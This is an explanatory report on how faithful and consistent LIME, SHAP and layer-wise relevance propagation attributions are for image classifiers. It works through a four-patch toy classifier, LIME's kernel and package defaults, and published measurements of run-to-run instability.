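# How faithful and consistent are LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation explanations of image classifiers?

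## Attribution maps, and what faithfulness and consistency mean

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as the handwritten digits 0 to 9. Most classifiers today are neural networks with thousands or millions of numerical weights, and reading the weights does not explain why the network classified a particular 4 as a 9. Feature attribution methods try to explain the result for one picture at a time by giving each part of the picture a number for how much it contributed.

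Three widely used methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image; SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides the output among the features by a rule from game theory; and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network to the pixels. These methods can give different numbers for the same image, and LIME can give different numbers on two runs. The two properties that matter most here are therefore faithfulness, which is whether the numbers match what the classifier does, and consistency, which is whether they stay the same when someone computes the explanation again.

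### From pixels to class scores

The input to an image classifier is a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels and so 784 brightness values; a colour image has three values per pixel. The network processes these numbers in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer has one output per class, and training on labelled images adjusts the weights until the output for the correct class is usually the largest.

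These final outputs, the logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function usually converts them to probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second logit drops to 0, the probability of the first class rises to 0.79 although its own logit has not changed. An explanation of the probability therefore also depends on evidence about the other classes. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explain the logit. Other studies explain the probability, and "score" can mean either.

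An attribution map gives each pixel or image region a number for its contribution to the score for one class. The map depends on the network, the image and the class, so a single picture has a different map for "4" than for "9". *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display as a heatmap in the shape of the image, with red where a feature raises the score and blue where it lowers it. Much of the literature calls attribution maps "saliency maps". Instead of single pixels, a method may use superpixels, which are groups of adjacent, similar pixels that it switches on or off as one feature.

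A network has a fixed number of inputs and none of them can be left blank, so switching a feature off means replacing it with a value that stands for "absent". This value is called the baseline. Common choices are black, grey, the mean colour or a blurred copy of the image.

### A classifier with four patches

A very small classifier makes the definitions concrete. Its image has four patches, each on (1) or off (0), and its score for the class of interest is

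f = ReLU(p1 + p2 + p3 - 2) + 0.5 p4

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, uses a similar set-up. It divides a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels into four superpixels. The vector (0, 1, 1, 0) stands for the image with superpixels 2 and 3 intact and the other two painted black. Since each superpixel is either intact or black, there are sixteen versions of the image, and the four-patch classifier's scores for all sixteen fit in a small table.

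| Patches 1 to 3 | Score with patch 4 on | Score with patch 4 off |
|---|---|---|
| all three on | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| any two on | 0.5 | 0 |
| any one on | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three off | 0.5 | 0 |

The score is 1.5 with all patches on and 0 with all of them off. Patch 4 adds 0.5 whatever the others do. Patches 1 to 3 add 1, but only when all three are on. Removing any one of them from the full image lowers the score to 0.5, and removing the other two doesn't lower it further. Real networks contain many such interactions, which cause most of the trouble with attribution.

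### Why there is no ground truth

Training data consist of images and labels, with no record of which pixels the trained network depends on. Training rewards any pattern that separates the classes, including one in the background. Gevaert and colleagues find it very hard to determine which attribution method works best because there are no "perfect" attribution scores to compare against.

Anyone can calculate all sixteen scores of the four-patch classifier from its formula, but neither the formula nor the scores determine how patches 1, 2 and 3 should share the point that they produce jointly. Sarpong and Commey give a smaller example, the product of two features, f = x1 × x2, at x1 = x2 = 1. They apply Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the rate of change of the score along a straight line from the baseline to the input. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives 1/2. With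 the baseline (1, 0), the first receives 0 and the second receives 1. Each answer is valid relative to its own baseline, so they think the question of which is correct usually has no proper answer. However, someone who fixes the baseline and states what the numbers are supposed to predict can check them against the classifier's scores.

Looking at a map is a poor way to judge its faithfulness. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour maps that match their expectations, even when another method is closer to the network's behaviour. A strange-looking map may also be an accurate picture of a badly trained network. Researchers have built partial ground truth instead. Gevaert and colleagues describe a test by Yang and Kim, who pasted objects into background scenes and trained a network to classify either the object or the scene, so that the location of the relevant evidence was known in advance.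 The test works only on that artificial dataset, and it identifies where the evidence is but not how much each pixel contributed.

### Faithfulness

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. For an attribution map, this means how well the map matches what the classifier does when its input changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, more strictly requires an explanation to identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the classifier is right, so if the score depends on a hospital stamp in the corner of a scan, a faithful map marks the stamp.

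The definition doesn't specify which changes to the input count, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one explanation of the four-patch image reports only patch 1 and another reports only patch 4, so both have an explanation length, K, of one feature. Switching off patch 1 lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5, while switching off patch 4 lowers it only to 1.0, so the explanation that reports patch 1 looks more faithful. But if everything except the reported patch is switched off, the score is 0 for patch 1 and 0.5 for patch 4, so the explanation that reports patch 4 looks more faithful. Removing a patch shows how much the score depends on it while the rest of the image is there, and keeping only that patch shows how much of the score it can support by itself.

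Shanklin and colleagues show that published measures can disagree in the same way. They take three measures and prove that, for each pair, there is a model, an input and two explanations that the two measures rank in opposite order. They argue that the measures share an incompletely specified requirement, that an explanation accurately represent the model, and that evaluators have to justify the remaining choices by what the explanation is for. Other researchers they quote consider some of the measures too unreliable for real use. The four-patch case supports Shanklin and colleagues' view, since both tests there are exact and free of noise and they still disagree. A claim that a method "is faithful" is therefore incomplete without the name of the test.

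### Three kinds of consistency

"Consistency" has several meanings in this literature, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

Run-to-run consistency is how closely a method's explanations of the same image agree when the random seed (the number that starts a random number generator) changes. It matters for methods that draw random samples, as LIME and most practical versions of SHAP do. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) keeps the image, the classifier, the division into regions and the settings fixed, repeats LIME with fresh samples, and computes Spearman's rank correlation between the region scores for every pair of runs. The correlation is 1 when two runs rank the regions in the same order and -1 when the order is reversed. Consistency is the average over all pairs (45 pairs for ten runs). Because this measure uses only ranks, two runs can agree perfectly even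 when their region scores differ a good deal in size.

Sampling noise affects the ranking of features most where two features have nearly equal importance. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, treat each feature's attribution as a distribution over runs and measure how separate two distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, the separation is (2Φ(z) - 1)/Φ(z), where z = Δ/(2σ) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation gives about 0.55, and a gap of four gives 0.98. They then look for the largest k at which the top k features all stay separated by more than a chosen threshold. Below that point in the ranking, the order may be due only to the random seed.

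An explanation has iterated consistency if it agrees with the new explanation obtained after someone removes or keeps features according to it. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how this can fail. A neural network recommends 4 units of insulin and attributes 1, 1 and 2 of them to test results A, B and C. The doctor asks what would happen without C and expects about 2 units. Because the network is nonlinear, it might instead output 3 and attribute 1.5 each to A and B.

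They also prove that no method can avoid this for every network. Their strict definition of consistency requires the same explanatory function for every input, and their "efficiency" requires that function to equal the network's output on the input being explained. If both hold for every input, the explanatory function equals the network everywhere and is no simpler than it. Exact agreement is a strict standard, and they also measure the degree of inconsistency. Some disagreement after removing a patch can be correct. With patch 1 off, patches 2 and 3 can no longer raise the four-patch score. An explanation of the reduced image that gives them no credit is accurate, even though it contradicts any explanation of the full image that gave them credit.

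Stability is how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) lists stability and faithfulness as separate requirements for maps of image classifiers. Sarpong and Commey's axioms include a formal version, which requires a constant L such that the distance between two maps never exceeds L times the distance between the two images. A procedure that returned the same grey map for every image would satisfy this with L = 0, so Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, add a second condition, that clearly different cases should receive different explanations.

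Popular methods can produce unstable maps. Schuster and Boge cite experiments in which adding a constant to the input changed several kinds of saliency map while the network's prediction stayed the same. But instability can also come from the network itself. Conti and colleagues report an objection from Agarwal and others that stability measures tend to assume that the network behaves similarly on nearby inputs, which need not be true.

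None of these properties implies faithfulness. LRP with fixed rules involves no random draws, so it returns the same map every time, even if that map is wrong. Schuster and Boge point out that several methods can also agree on an explanation and all be mistaken. They treat consistency as necessary for trust but concede that it does not ensure correctness.

### The monotonicity axiom in the SHAP paper

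In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove that their attributions satisfy a property they call "consistency". This property compares two models on one image and does not concern seeds, repeated removal or altered images. A feature's marginal contribution is the change in score when that feature is switched on while the others stay as they are. If, for every combination of the other features, this contribution is at least as large in the second model as in the first, then the feature's attribution must also be at least as large in the second model.

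If 0.8 p4 replaces 0.5 p4 in the four-patch classifier, for example, patch 4 adds 0.8 instead of 0.5 in every combination, so its attribution must not fall. The idea comes from a 1985 theorem by Young on dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives Young's name for it, "strong monotonicity", and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) lists the same inequality for SHAP as "monotonicity". The rest of this report uses the clearer name "monotonicity axiom". A program that estimates SHAP values from random samples can produce different numbers on each run, even if the values being estimated obey the axiom. Zhang and colleagues note that even exact SHAP values lack iterated consistency.

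### Local and global

"Local" and "global" are also ambiguous. Gevaert and colleagues call an attribution local if it gives the importance of features in one sample, and global if it gives their importance across a whole dataset. Lundberg and Lee likewise call a method local when it explains a single prediction. In this sense, LIME, SHAP and LRP all produce local attributions when they explain one image.

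Ancona and colleagues instead use "local" and "global" for two kinds of attribution for a single input. A local attribution describes how the output responds to very small changes around that input. A global attribution describes how much each feature contributes to the output compared with a baseline. Their example is a formula for the capital that two investments yield after ten years, C = 1.05 x1 + 10 x2. The local attributions are the two rates, 1.05 and 10, which show that an extra dollar would yield more in the second investment. But if someone put 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, then against a baseline of no investment, the first contributed 105,000 dollars of the total and the second 10,000, which reverses the ranking.

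The rest of this report uses "local" and "global" in these second senses, and calls the importance of a feature over many images "dataset-level importance". In the investment example, the global attributions add up to 115,000 dollars, which is the difference between the outcome and the baseline. This property is called completeness, though other authors call it "efficiency" or "local accuracy". For the four-patch image with an all-off baseline, completeness requires the four attributions to add up to 1.5, but it does not determine how much of that each patch receives.

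## How LIME explains one image

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image. It fits a simple model, called the surrogate model, to these outputs. The surrogate is usually linear, and its coefficients form the attribution map. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier, including text and image classifiers.

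### The steps

To explain the score for one class, LIME does the following.

1. It divides the image into d superpixels with a segmentation algorithm.
2. It draws random masks. A mask is a list of d ones and zeros, with 1 for a superpixel that stays on and 0 for one that goes off.
3. For each mask it makes a copy of the image and covers the switched-off superpixels with a baseline, such as grey.
4. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score.
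5. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original image.
6. It fits a linear model that predicts the score from the mask, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count for more.
7. It reports the K superpixels with the largest coefficients.

In the four-patch image, the mask (1, 1, 0, 1) switches off patch 3, and the classifier returns 0.5. The surrogate has the form b0 + b1 z1 + b2 z2 + b3 z3 + b4 z4, where z1 to z4 are the mask's entries. Switching patch 3 on therefore adds b3 to the surrogate's score.

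Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to Inception, a large image network, using a photograph for which the network's top class was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32. They kept ten superpixels and greyed out the rest. The remaining parts included the fretboard, which suggested to them why the network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

### The objective and the kernel

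Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an image x as the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier's score, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. For linear surrogates, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies:

L = Σ π(z) (f(z) - g(z'))²

where z is a copy and z' is its mask. The weight π comes from the kernel, a function that turns distance into closeness:

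π(z) = exp(-D(x, z)² / σ²)

For images, D is the Euclidean distance between pixel values, and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 0.37 for a copy at distance σ and 0.02 for one at 2σ.

The complexity term Ω is zero for a model with at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite for any other. Finding the exact minimum would require comparing a huge number of sets of K superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues instead choose K superpixels with the Lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit their coefficients by least squares.

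### What the public package computes

Most people who use LIME run the public Python package, whose image code differs from the 2016 paper at nearly every step. The LIME documentation gives some of the defaults, and Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) describe others in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, a mathematical analysis of LIME for images.

| Step | 2016 paper | Package default |
|---|---|---|
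| Segmentation | any standard algorithm | quickshift (kernel size 4, maximum distance 200, ratio 0.2) |
| Masks | draw how many superpixels stay on, then which ones | each superpixel stays on with probability 1/2 |
| Number of copies | no fixed number for images | 1,000 |
| Baseline | grey | mean colour of each superpixel |
| Distance D | Euclidean, between images | cosine, between masks |
| Kernel | exp(-D²/σ²) | exp(-D²/(2ν²)), with width ν = 0.25 |
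| Fit | Lasso, then least squares | ridge regression, penalty 1 |
| K | 10 in the guitar example | no practical limit in the fit; 5 positive superpixels in the display |

Ridge regression multiplies the sum of the squared coefficients by the penalty and adds the result to the error. This pulls all coefficients towards zero without removing any. LIME cuts the list to five only at the display stage, and the next section covers the effects of doing so.

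Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with three colour coordinates and two position coordinates, and groups pixels around the places where these points are densest. On photographs from a large recognition benchmark, Garreau and Mardaoui obtained about 60 superpixels per image. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared quickshift with three alternatives on biological images. The regions LIME selected varied strongly with the algorithm, which shows that a LIME map depends on the segmentation as well as the classifier. Quickshift's regions agreed least with the areas marked in a human reference, though this agreement does not measure faithfulness.

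If a mask switches off s of the d superpixels, its cosine distance from the full image is 1 - √(1 - s/d), so the weight depends only on the share of superpixels that are off. In the four-patch image, at the default width, the weight is 1 for the full image, 0.87 with one patch off, 0.50 with two off and 0.14 with three off. Hiding a superpixel that covers a large stretch of sky therefore lowers a copy's weight as much as hiding a tiny one. *Image Segmentation*, from the documentation of the related package VisuaLIME, warns that this distance is a poor measure when segments differ greatly in size, and advises users to compute distances between the images themselves.

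The default baseline, which paints each superpixel in its own mean colour, can make important regions disappear from the explanation. Segmentation produces superpixels of nearly uniform colour, so this changes them very little. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that a superpixel's coefficient can then be near zero even if the classifier depends on it. In the extreme case of the four-patch image, each patch is uniformly 1. Its mean is also 1, so every altered copy is identical to the original and all four coefficients are 0. The calculations below therefore use black (0) as the baseline. A code example on Snyk's *lime.wrappers.scikit image.SegmentationAlgorithm* page also sets the fill colour to 0. However, black and grey patches produce pictures unlike any photograph. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes a variant, LIME-G, that fills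 the gaps with synthesised image content and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged.

### What the coefficients converge to

A LIME run with 1,000 random masks contains sampling noise. To remove this noise from their analysis, Garreau and Mardaoui let the number of masks grow without limit. They also set the penalty to zero, which they justify by noting that masked copies far outnumber superpixels. They prove that the coefficients then converge to fixed values for any classifier with bounded output. The proof follows the plan of Garreau's earlier analyses of LIME for tables and text. It also gives a number of masks sufficient for a chosen precision, but this number grows with d⁷ and exp(4/ν²). The second factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width, so the result doesn't help in choosing a sample size.

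The limit is easiest to read when the kernel is so wide that all masks weigh the same. The coefficient of a superpixel is then the average score over all masks that leave it on, minus the average score over all masks that switch it off. (Garreau and Mardaoui write this as twice the difference between the average with the superpixel on and the overall average, which is the same number.)

In the four-patch classifier, eight masks leave patch 1 on. Patches 2 and 3 are both on in a quarter of them, which contributes 0.25 to the average score, and patch 4 is on in half of them, which contributes another 0.25. The average is 0.5. In the eight masks without patch 1, only patch 4 can contribute, and the average is 0.25. The coefficient of patch 1 is the difference, 0.25, and patches 2 and 3 have the same coefficient by symmetry. For patch 4 the averages are 0.625 and 0.125, so its coefficient is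 0.5. The whole surrogate is

g = -0.25 + 0.25 (p1 + p2 + p3) + 0.5 p4

This model gives the full image a score of 1.0, although the classifier gives it 1.5. The coefficients add up to 1.25, so they lack completeness. A linear model cannot reproduce the one point that the classifier adds to the score only when three patches are on together, and the surrogate accounts for 64% of the variance of the scores. The package returns this figure, R², with each explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing users an estimate of fit, since a strongly non-linear classifier may have no faithful linear explanation.

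Garreau and Mardaoui derive a general rule for such cases, using a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel has a coefficient of 1 and all others have 0. If the shape spreads over p superpixels, each has a coefficient of about 1/2^(p-1) when the kernel is wide. They check the formula by running LIME five times on an MNIST digit, with 1,000 masks, the default penalty and a black baseline, and the measured coefficients match it.

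They regard the result as reassuring because only the relevant superpixels receive credit. But the coefficients shrink quickly as the shape covers more superpixels. If it covers six, each has a coefficient of about 0.03, although removing any one of them would take the score from 1 to 0. A region that always adds 0.05 on its own would rank above all six. The coefficients also don't reflect how much of the shape each superpixel contains. If a tiny corner of the shape crosses into a second superpixel, both superpixels get a coefficient of about a half.

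### How the kernel width changes the question

Narrowing the kernel reduces the influence of masks with many patches turned off. The table gives the coefficients for the four patches, assuming unlimited samples, no penalty and a black baseline.

| Kernel width ν | Patches 1 to 3, each | Patch 4 | Surrogate's score for the full image |
|---|---|---|---|
| very wide | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
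| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.47 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The last row follows from counting. At width 0.1, a mask with two patches off has about 3% of the weight of a mask with one patch off, and this share goes to zero as the width shrinks. In the end only five masks matter: the full image and the four masks that switch off a single patch. The surrogate has five adjustable numbers, an intercept and four coefficients, so it can match all five scores exactly. It must therefore give 1.5 for the full image, 0.5 when patch 1, 2 or 3 is missing, and 1.0 when patch 4 is missing. Each coefficient is the drop in score from removing that one patch, which gives 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. (Patch 4 moves slightly away from 0.5 at intermediate widths because the weights make the patches' on/off states statistically dependent, and the fit assigns it a little of the others' joint effect.)

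With a wide kernel, a coefficient measures how much a patch adds to the score on average when each of the others has an even chance of being hidden, while with a narrow kernel it measures how much the score falls when only that patch is hidden. Both are accurate for the same classifier, but they reverse the ranking of the patches. An explanation limited to one patch (K = 1) shows patch 4 at the default width and one of the other three at width 0.1.

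A blog post in the LIME repository explains a text classifier by subtracting coefficients from its prediction. Without the words "Host" and "NNTP", the predicted probability of "atheism" should fall to about 0.57 - 0.14 - 0.12 = 0.31, which is close to the classifier's actual output, according to the post. In the four-patch image, the same subtraction with wide-kernel coefficients predicts a score of 1.25 after patch 1 is removed, but the true score is 0.5. The narrow-kernel coefficients get this right but predict -0.5 after patches 1 and 2 are removed, when the true score is again 0.5. R² would not reveal the second error, because narrowing the kernel reduces the weight of the masks that the surrogate gets wrong, so R² approaches 1.

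In the actual package, narrowing the kernel also increases the effect of the ridge penalty. At width 0.05, a run of 1,000 masks includes about 62 copies with only patch 1 missing, each with a weight of 0.028. Their combined weight is 1.7, not much more than the penalty of 1, so ridge regression shrinks the coefficients to about 0.61 for patches 1 to 3 and 0.29 for patch 4. At the default width, the shrinkage is only about 1%.

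### In what sense LIME is local

The L in LIME stands for "local", meaning that Ribeiro and colleagues want the surrogate to match the classifier near the image. LIME pursues this by giving more weight to altered copies that are closer to the image. But even the closest copy lacks an entire superpixel, so LIME doesn't measure what happens when a pixel becomes slightly darker. Its coefficients resemble what the previous section called global attributions, which compare the image with a baseline.

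The clearest case is a linear classifier, for which Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficient for a superpixel is the sum, over its pixels, of the classifier's weight times the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline. This holds for any kernel width. LIME would therefore give the global attributions for the two investments in the previous section, not the rates. In Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector, slightly dimming a pixel that is well above the threshold doesn't change the output, so every local attribution is zero, but LIME gives the superpixel that contains the shape a coefficient of 1.

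They also compared LIME with Integrated Gradients, summed over each superpixel, on 1,000 images per dataset. They measured the overlap between the two methods' top five superpixels as the number in both lists divided by the number in at least one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. On larger photographs it was between 0.35 and 0.43 for three standard networks, against about 0.05 for a random choice. The two methods often pick the same regions, though less often in complex networks, and their coefficients differed considerably. The link also requires a smooth classifier. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has a gradient of zero everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives every superpixel a score of zero.

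The number of superpixels also affects how local the weights make LIME. With 100 superpixels and a probability of 1/2 for each, about 95% of masks switch off between 40 and 60 of them. At the default width, those masks have weights between 0.67 and 0.34, so a copy with 40 superpixels missing counts only twice as much as one with 60 missing. Copies with a single superpixel missing practically never occur. If the four-patch image had 96 more patches that the classifier ignored, the coefficients of patches 1 to 3 at the default width would fall from 0.45 to about 0.26, almost the wide-kernel value. The sampling scheme in the 2016 paper instead first draws the number of superpixels that stay on, so about one mask in a hundred would have exactly one superpixel off.

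DIANNA, an explanation library that wraps the LIME package, gives even more weight to copies that differ greatly from the original image. Its *Source code for lime_image* sets the kernel width to 25. At that width, even a completely blank copy has a weight of 0.999, and the coefficients are averages over images with about half of their regions hidden.

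## Why LIME explanations come out short and change from run to run

A LIME explanation of a photograph usually highlights about five of some sixty superpixels, because the display shows only K regions. Another run on the same photograph can highlight a partly different five because each run draws new random masks, and several settings affect how much those draws matter. An explanation can also be short in the sense that its coefficients are too small to account for the classifier's score. The table lists these causes separately.

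| Cause | Effect on length and size | Effect on agreement between runs | User setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at K regions | fewer regions | disagreement if regions tie at the cut-off | K |
| Ridge penalty | smaller coefficients, but all regions stay | little on its own | penalty strength |
| Too few masks | none on average | noisier coefficients | number of altered copies |
| Very small sample weights | coefficients near zero | much noisier rankings | distance and kernel width |
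| Many small superpixels | smaller coefficients, and K regions cover less of the image | more near-ties | segmentation algorithm |

The package has a default for each of these settings, so a user can run LIME without choosing any of them.

### The cut-off at K regions

The user has to choose K, the number of features in the explanation, before seeing the coefficients. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, point out that the chosen K may be too high or too low. They agree that people find a short list easier to read than a full one, but it can leave out much of what produced the score.

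With equally weighted masks and K = 2, the explanation of the four-patch image contains patch 4 (coefficient 0.5) and one of the others (0.25). Refitting the surrogate to these two patches leaves their coefficients unchanged. The refitted surrogate gives the full image a score of 0.75, while the surrogate with all four patches gives it 1.0 and the classifier gives it 1.5. The two-patch surrogate accounts for 45% of the variance, down from 64% with all four patches.

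Amparore and colleagues measure this loss with "local concordance", which is 1 minus the absolute difference between the classifier's score and the surrogate's score after the cut, or 0 if that number is negative. Local concordance falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the four-patch image. In one of their examples, a random forest uses ten features to predict whether someone frequently consumes caffeine, and LIME explanations with K = 4 have an average concordance of 0.78. SHAP has the same problem. Its four largest contributions for the same prediction gave 0.67, although the model's output was 0.72.

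The default image display also leaves out superpixels with negative coefficients, even when those coefficients are large, so a reader sees only some of the evidence for the class and none against it.

### Three equal patches and one place

The cut-off can also make an explanation change from run to run. With K = 2, the explanation always includes patch 4 and one of three equal patches. In each run, the random masks put one of the three slightly ahead. The classifier treats the three patches alike, so each is selected a third of the time.

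Two runs therefore report the same pair with probability 1/3, and their Jaccard overlap (the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in at least one) is then 1. Otherwise they share patch 4 and name three different patches between them, so the overlap is 1/3. The mean overlap is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9

The same calculation for other values of K gives the following.

| K | Patches in the explanation | Chance that two runs agree | Mean Jaccard overlap |
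|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | patch 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | patch 4 and one of patches 1 to 3 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| 3 | patch 4 and two of patches 1 to 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | all four | 1 | 1 |

Runs agree perfectly at K = 1 and K = 4 because the cut-off doesn't fall among the tied patches. Narrowing the kernel doesn't remove the tie. With a very narrow kernel, patches 1 to 3 rank above patch 4, so an explanation with K = 2 contains two of the three tied patches. The mean overlap is again 5/9.

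Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, found a similar pattern in medical data. They trained a random forest of 500 trees on a breast cancer dataset and explained one prediction 100 times, using 1,000 random samples and selecting K = 5 features each time. LIME consistently selected the same three features, though their order changed, and filled the other two places with different features in different runs. They argue that the instability comes partly from the Lasso, which tends to select spurious features early.

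### How much noise the random masks leave

With equally weighted masks, a coefficient is the difference between two average scores, and each average covers about half of the n masks. Let s be the standard deviation of the part of the score that the surrogate fails to fit. The coefficient then has a standard error of about

√(s²/(n/2) + s²/(n/2)) = 2s/√n

In the four-patch image, the classifier's score minus the surrogate's score depends only on patches 1 to 3. It is 0.25 when all three are off, 0 when one is on, -0.25 when two are on, and 0.5 when all three are on. These cases have probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The mean squared difference is 0.0625, so s is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.5/√n.

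The noise is 0.05 for 100 masks, 0.016 for 1,000 and 0.0016 for 100,000. Patch 4 leads by 0.25, so noise of this size almost never displaces it. But the true gap between patches 1, 2 and 3 is zero, so which of them ranks highest is random. More masks shrink the winning margin without making the winner more predictable. Two runs with a million masks each would pick the same patch one time in three, as would two runs with a thousand.

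With a near-tie, however, using enough masks will eventually make the ranking consistent. Suppose the classifier added another 0.01 to the score whenever patch 1 was on, raising that patch's coefficient to 0.26. With 1,000 masks, patch 1 would rank above patch 2 in about 74% of runs. Raising this to 97.5% would take about 9,600 masks, and halving the gap between the coefficients would quadruple that number.

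Under this formula, sampling noise also depends on the classifier. A linear surrogate can match a linear classifier exactly, so s is zero and there is almost no sampling noise. The less linear the classifier, the larger s becomes. Amparore and colleagues found roughly this on four tabular datasets, where they explained 100 instances 50 times each for six kinds of classifier. Small neural networks and support vector machines, which can have curved boundaries between classes, had the least repeatable explanations. On a heart-risk dataset, agreement tended to fall as they added neurons and layers to the network, though not in a simple pattern.

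Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, distinguish sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations, including the random masks and the choice of settings, such as the sample size and how far the samples lie from the input. They also found that explanations of the same classifier can look sensible for one input and meaningless for another. In their main test, they ran LIME 100 times on one input and counted how often each feature reached the top three. For a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "electronics" and "cryptography", every run on one post selected the same relevant words, including "crypto". The words for another post were uninformative, although the classifier was 92% accurate on test data.

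### Sample weights close to zero

In the four-patch image with 1,000 equally weighted masks, the ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients by only about 0.4%, which has practically no effect on their order. The penalty matters much more when the kernel gives the altered copies tiny weights.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) attributes much of LIME's instability to this combination. In its formula, a copy with s superpixels switched off has the weight exp(-s/σ²). At a kernel width σ of 0.25, each additional missing superpixel divides the weight by about nine million. With 20 superpixels, a typical mask switches off ten, which gives a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Copies with at most one superpixel off have weights of at least about 10⁻⁷, but only about one mask in 50,000 produces such a copy.

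The penalty then dominates even in the four-patch image. In a run of 1,000 masks, the copies with only patch 1 missing have a combined weight of about 0.000007, while the penalty is 1. The coefficient of patch 1 shrinks to about 0.000007, although removing the patch lowers the score by one point.

Tiny weights also make the ranking random. In a run of 1,000 masks over 20 superpixels, the altered copies closest to the image are usually missing three or four superpixels. These few copies largely determine the ranking because their weights are much larger than all the others. Another run has different closest copies, so it can produce a different ranking.

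Tan and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs, with ten random seeds per photograph. They used a standard convolutional network, then repeated the test on a small transformer. At width 0.25, the top 20 superpixels from two LIME runs had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 masks. For one photograph, the overlap stayed below 0.4 with 16,384 masks. The surrogate's R² was also close to zero, meaning the surrogate gave nearly the same output for every mask.

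They also removed the weights and the penalty separately. Agreement at small widths improved clearly without the weights but only slightly without the penalty. The penalty therefore seems to explain the near-zero coefficients better than it explains their changes from run to run. Even without a penalty, the regression has too few copies with significant weight to determine all the coefficients.

However, Tan and colleagues set the distance to Euclidean, so these results don't describe the package's default settings. Under the default cosine distance, which Garreau and Mardaoui analyse, a thousand copies with half their superpixels missing have a combined weight of about 500, so a penalty of 1 has little effect.

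A more recent test with the default settings found much better agreement. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) explained 100 ImageNet photographs ten times each, keeping the superpixels fixed and changing only the masks. LIME's average Kendall's W was 0.889, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between runs on how the regions rank) to 1 (identical rankings).

The two figures are not directly comparable because Lindl and colleagues first chose the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients, then compared how the runs ranked them. W therefore does not directly count superpixels that enter or leave the list. But the distance setting probably explains much of the difference. A claim that LIME is unstable needs to specify the distance, the kernel width and the number of masks. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that the kernel width is particularly hard to tune when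 there are many features.

### The choice of segmentation

Segmentation determines how many coefficients LIME has to estimate. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* examines how segmentation affects LIME's explanations of a network trained to classify scanned invoices, budgets and forms. The study used a black baseline and no penalty, so a penalty cannot explain the differences between runs. The table gives the surrogate's R² and the average rank correlation between runs.

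| Segmentation | Rank correlation between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift (package default) | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC, which makes compact superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around detected text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
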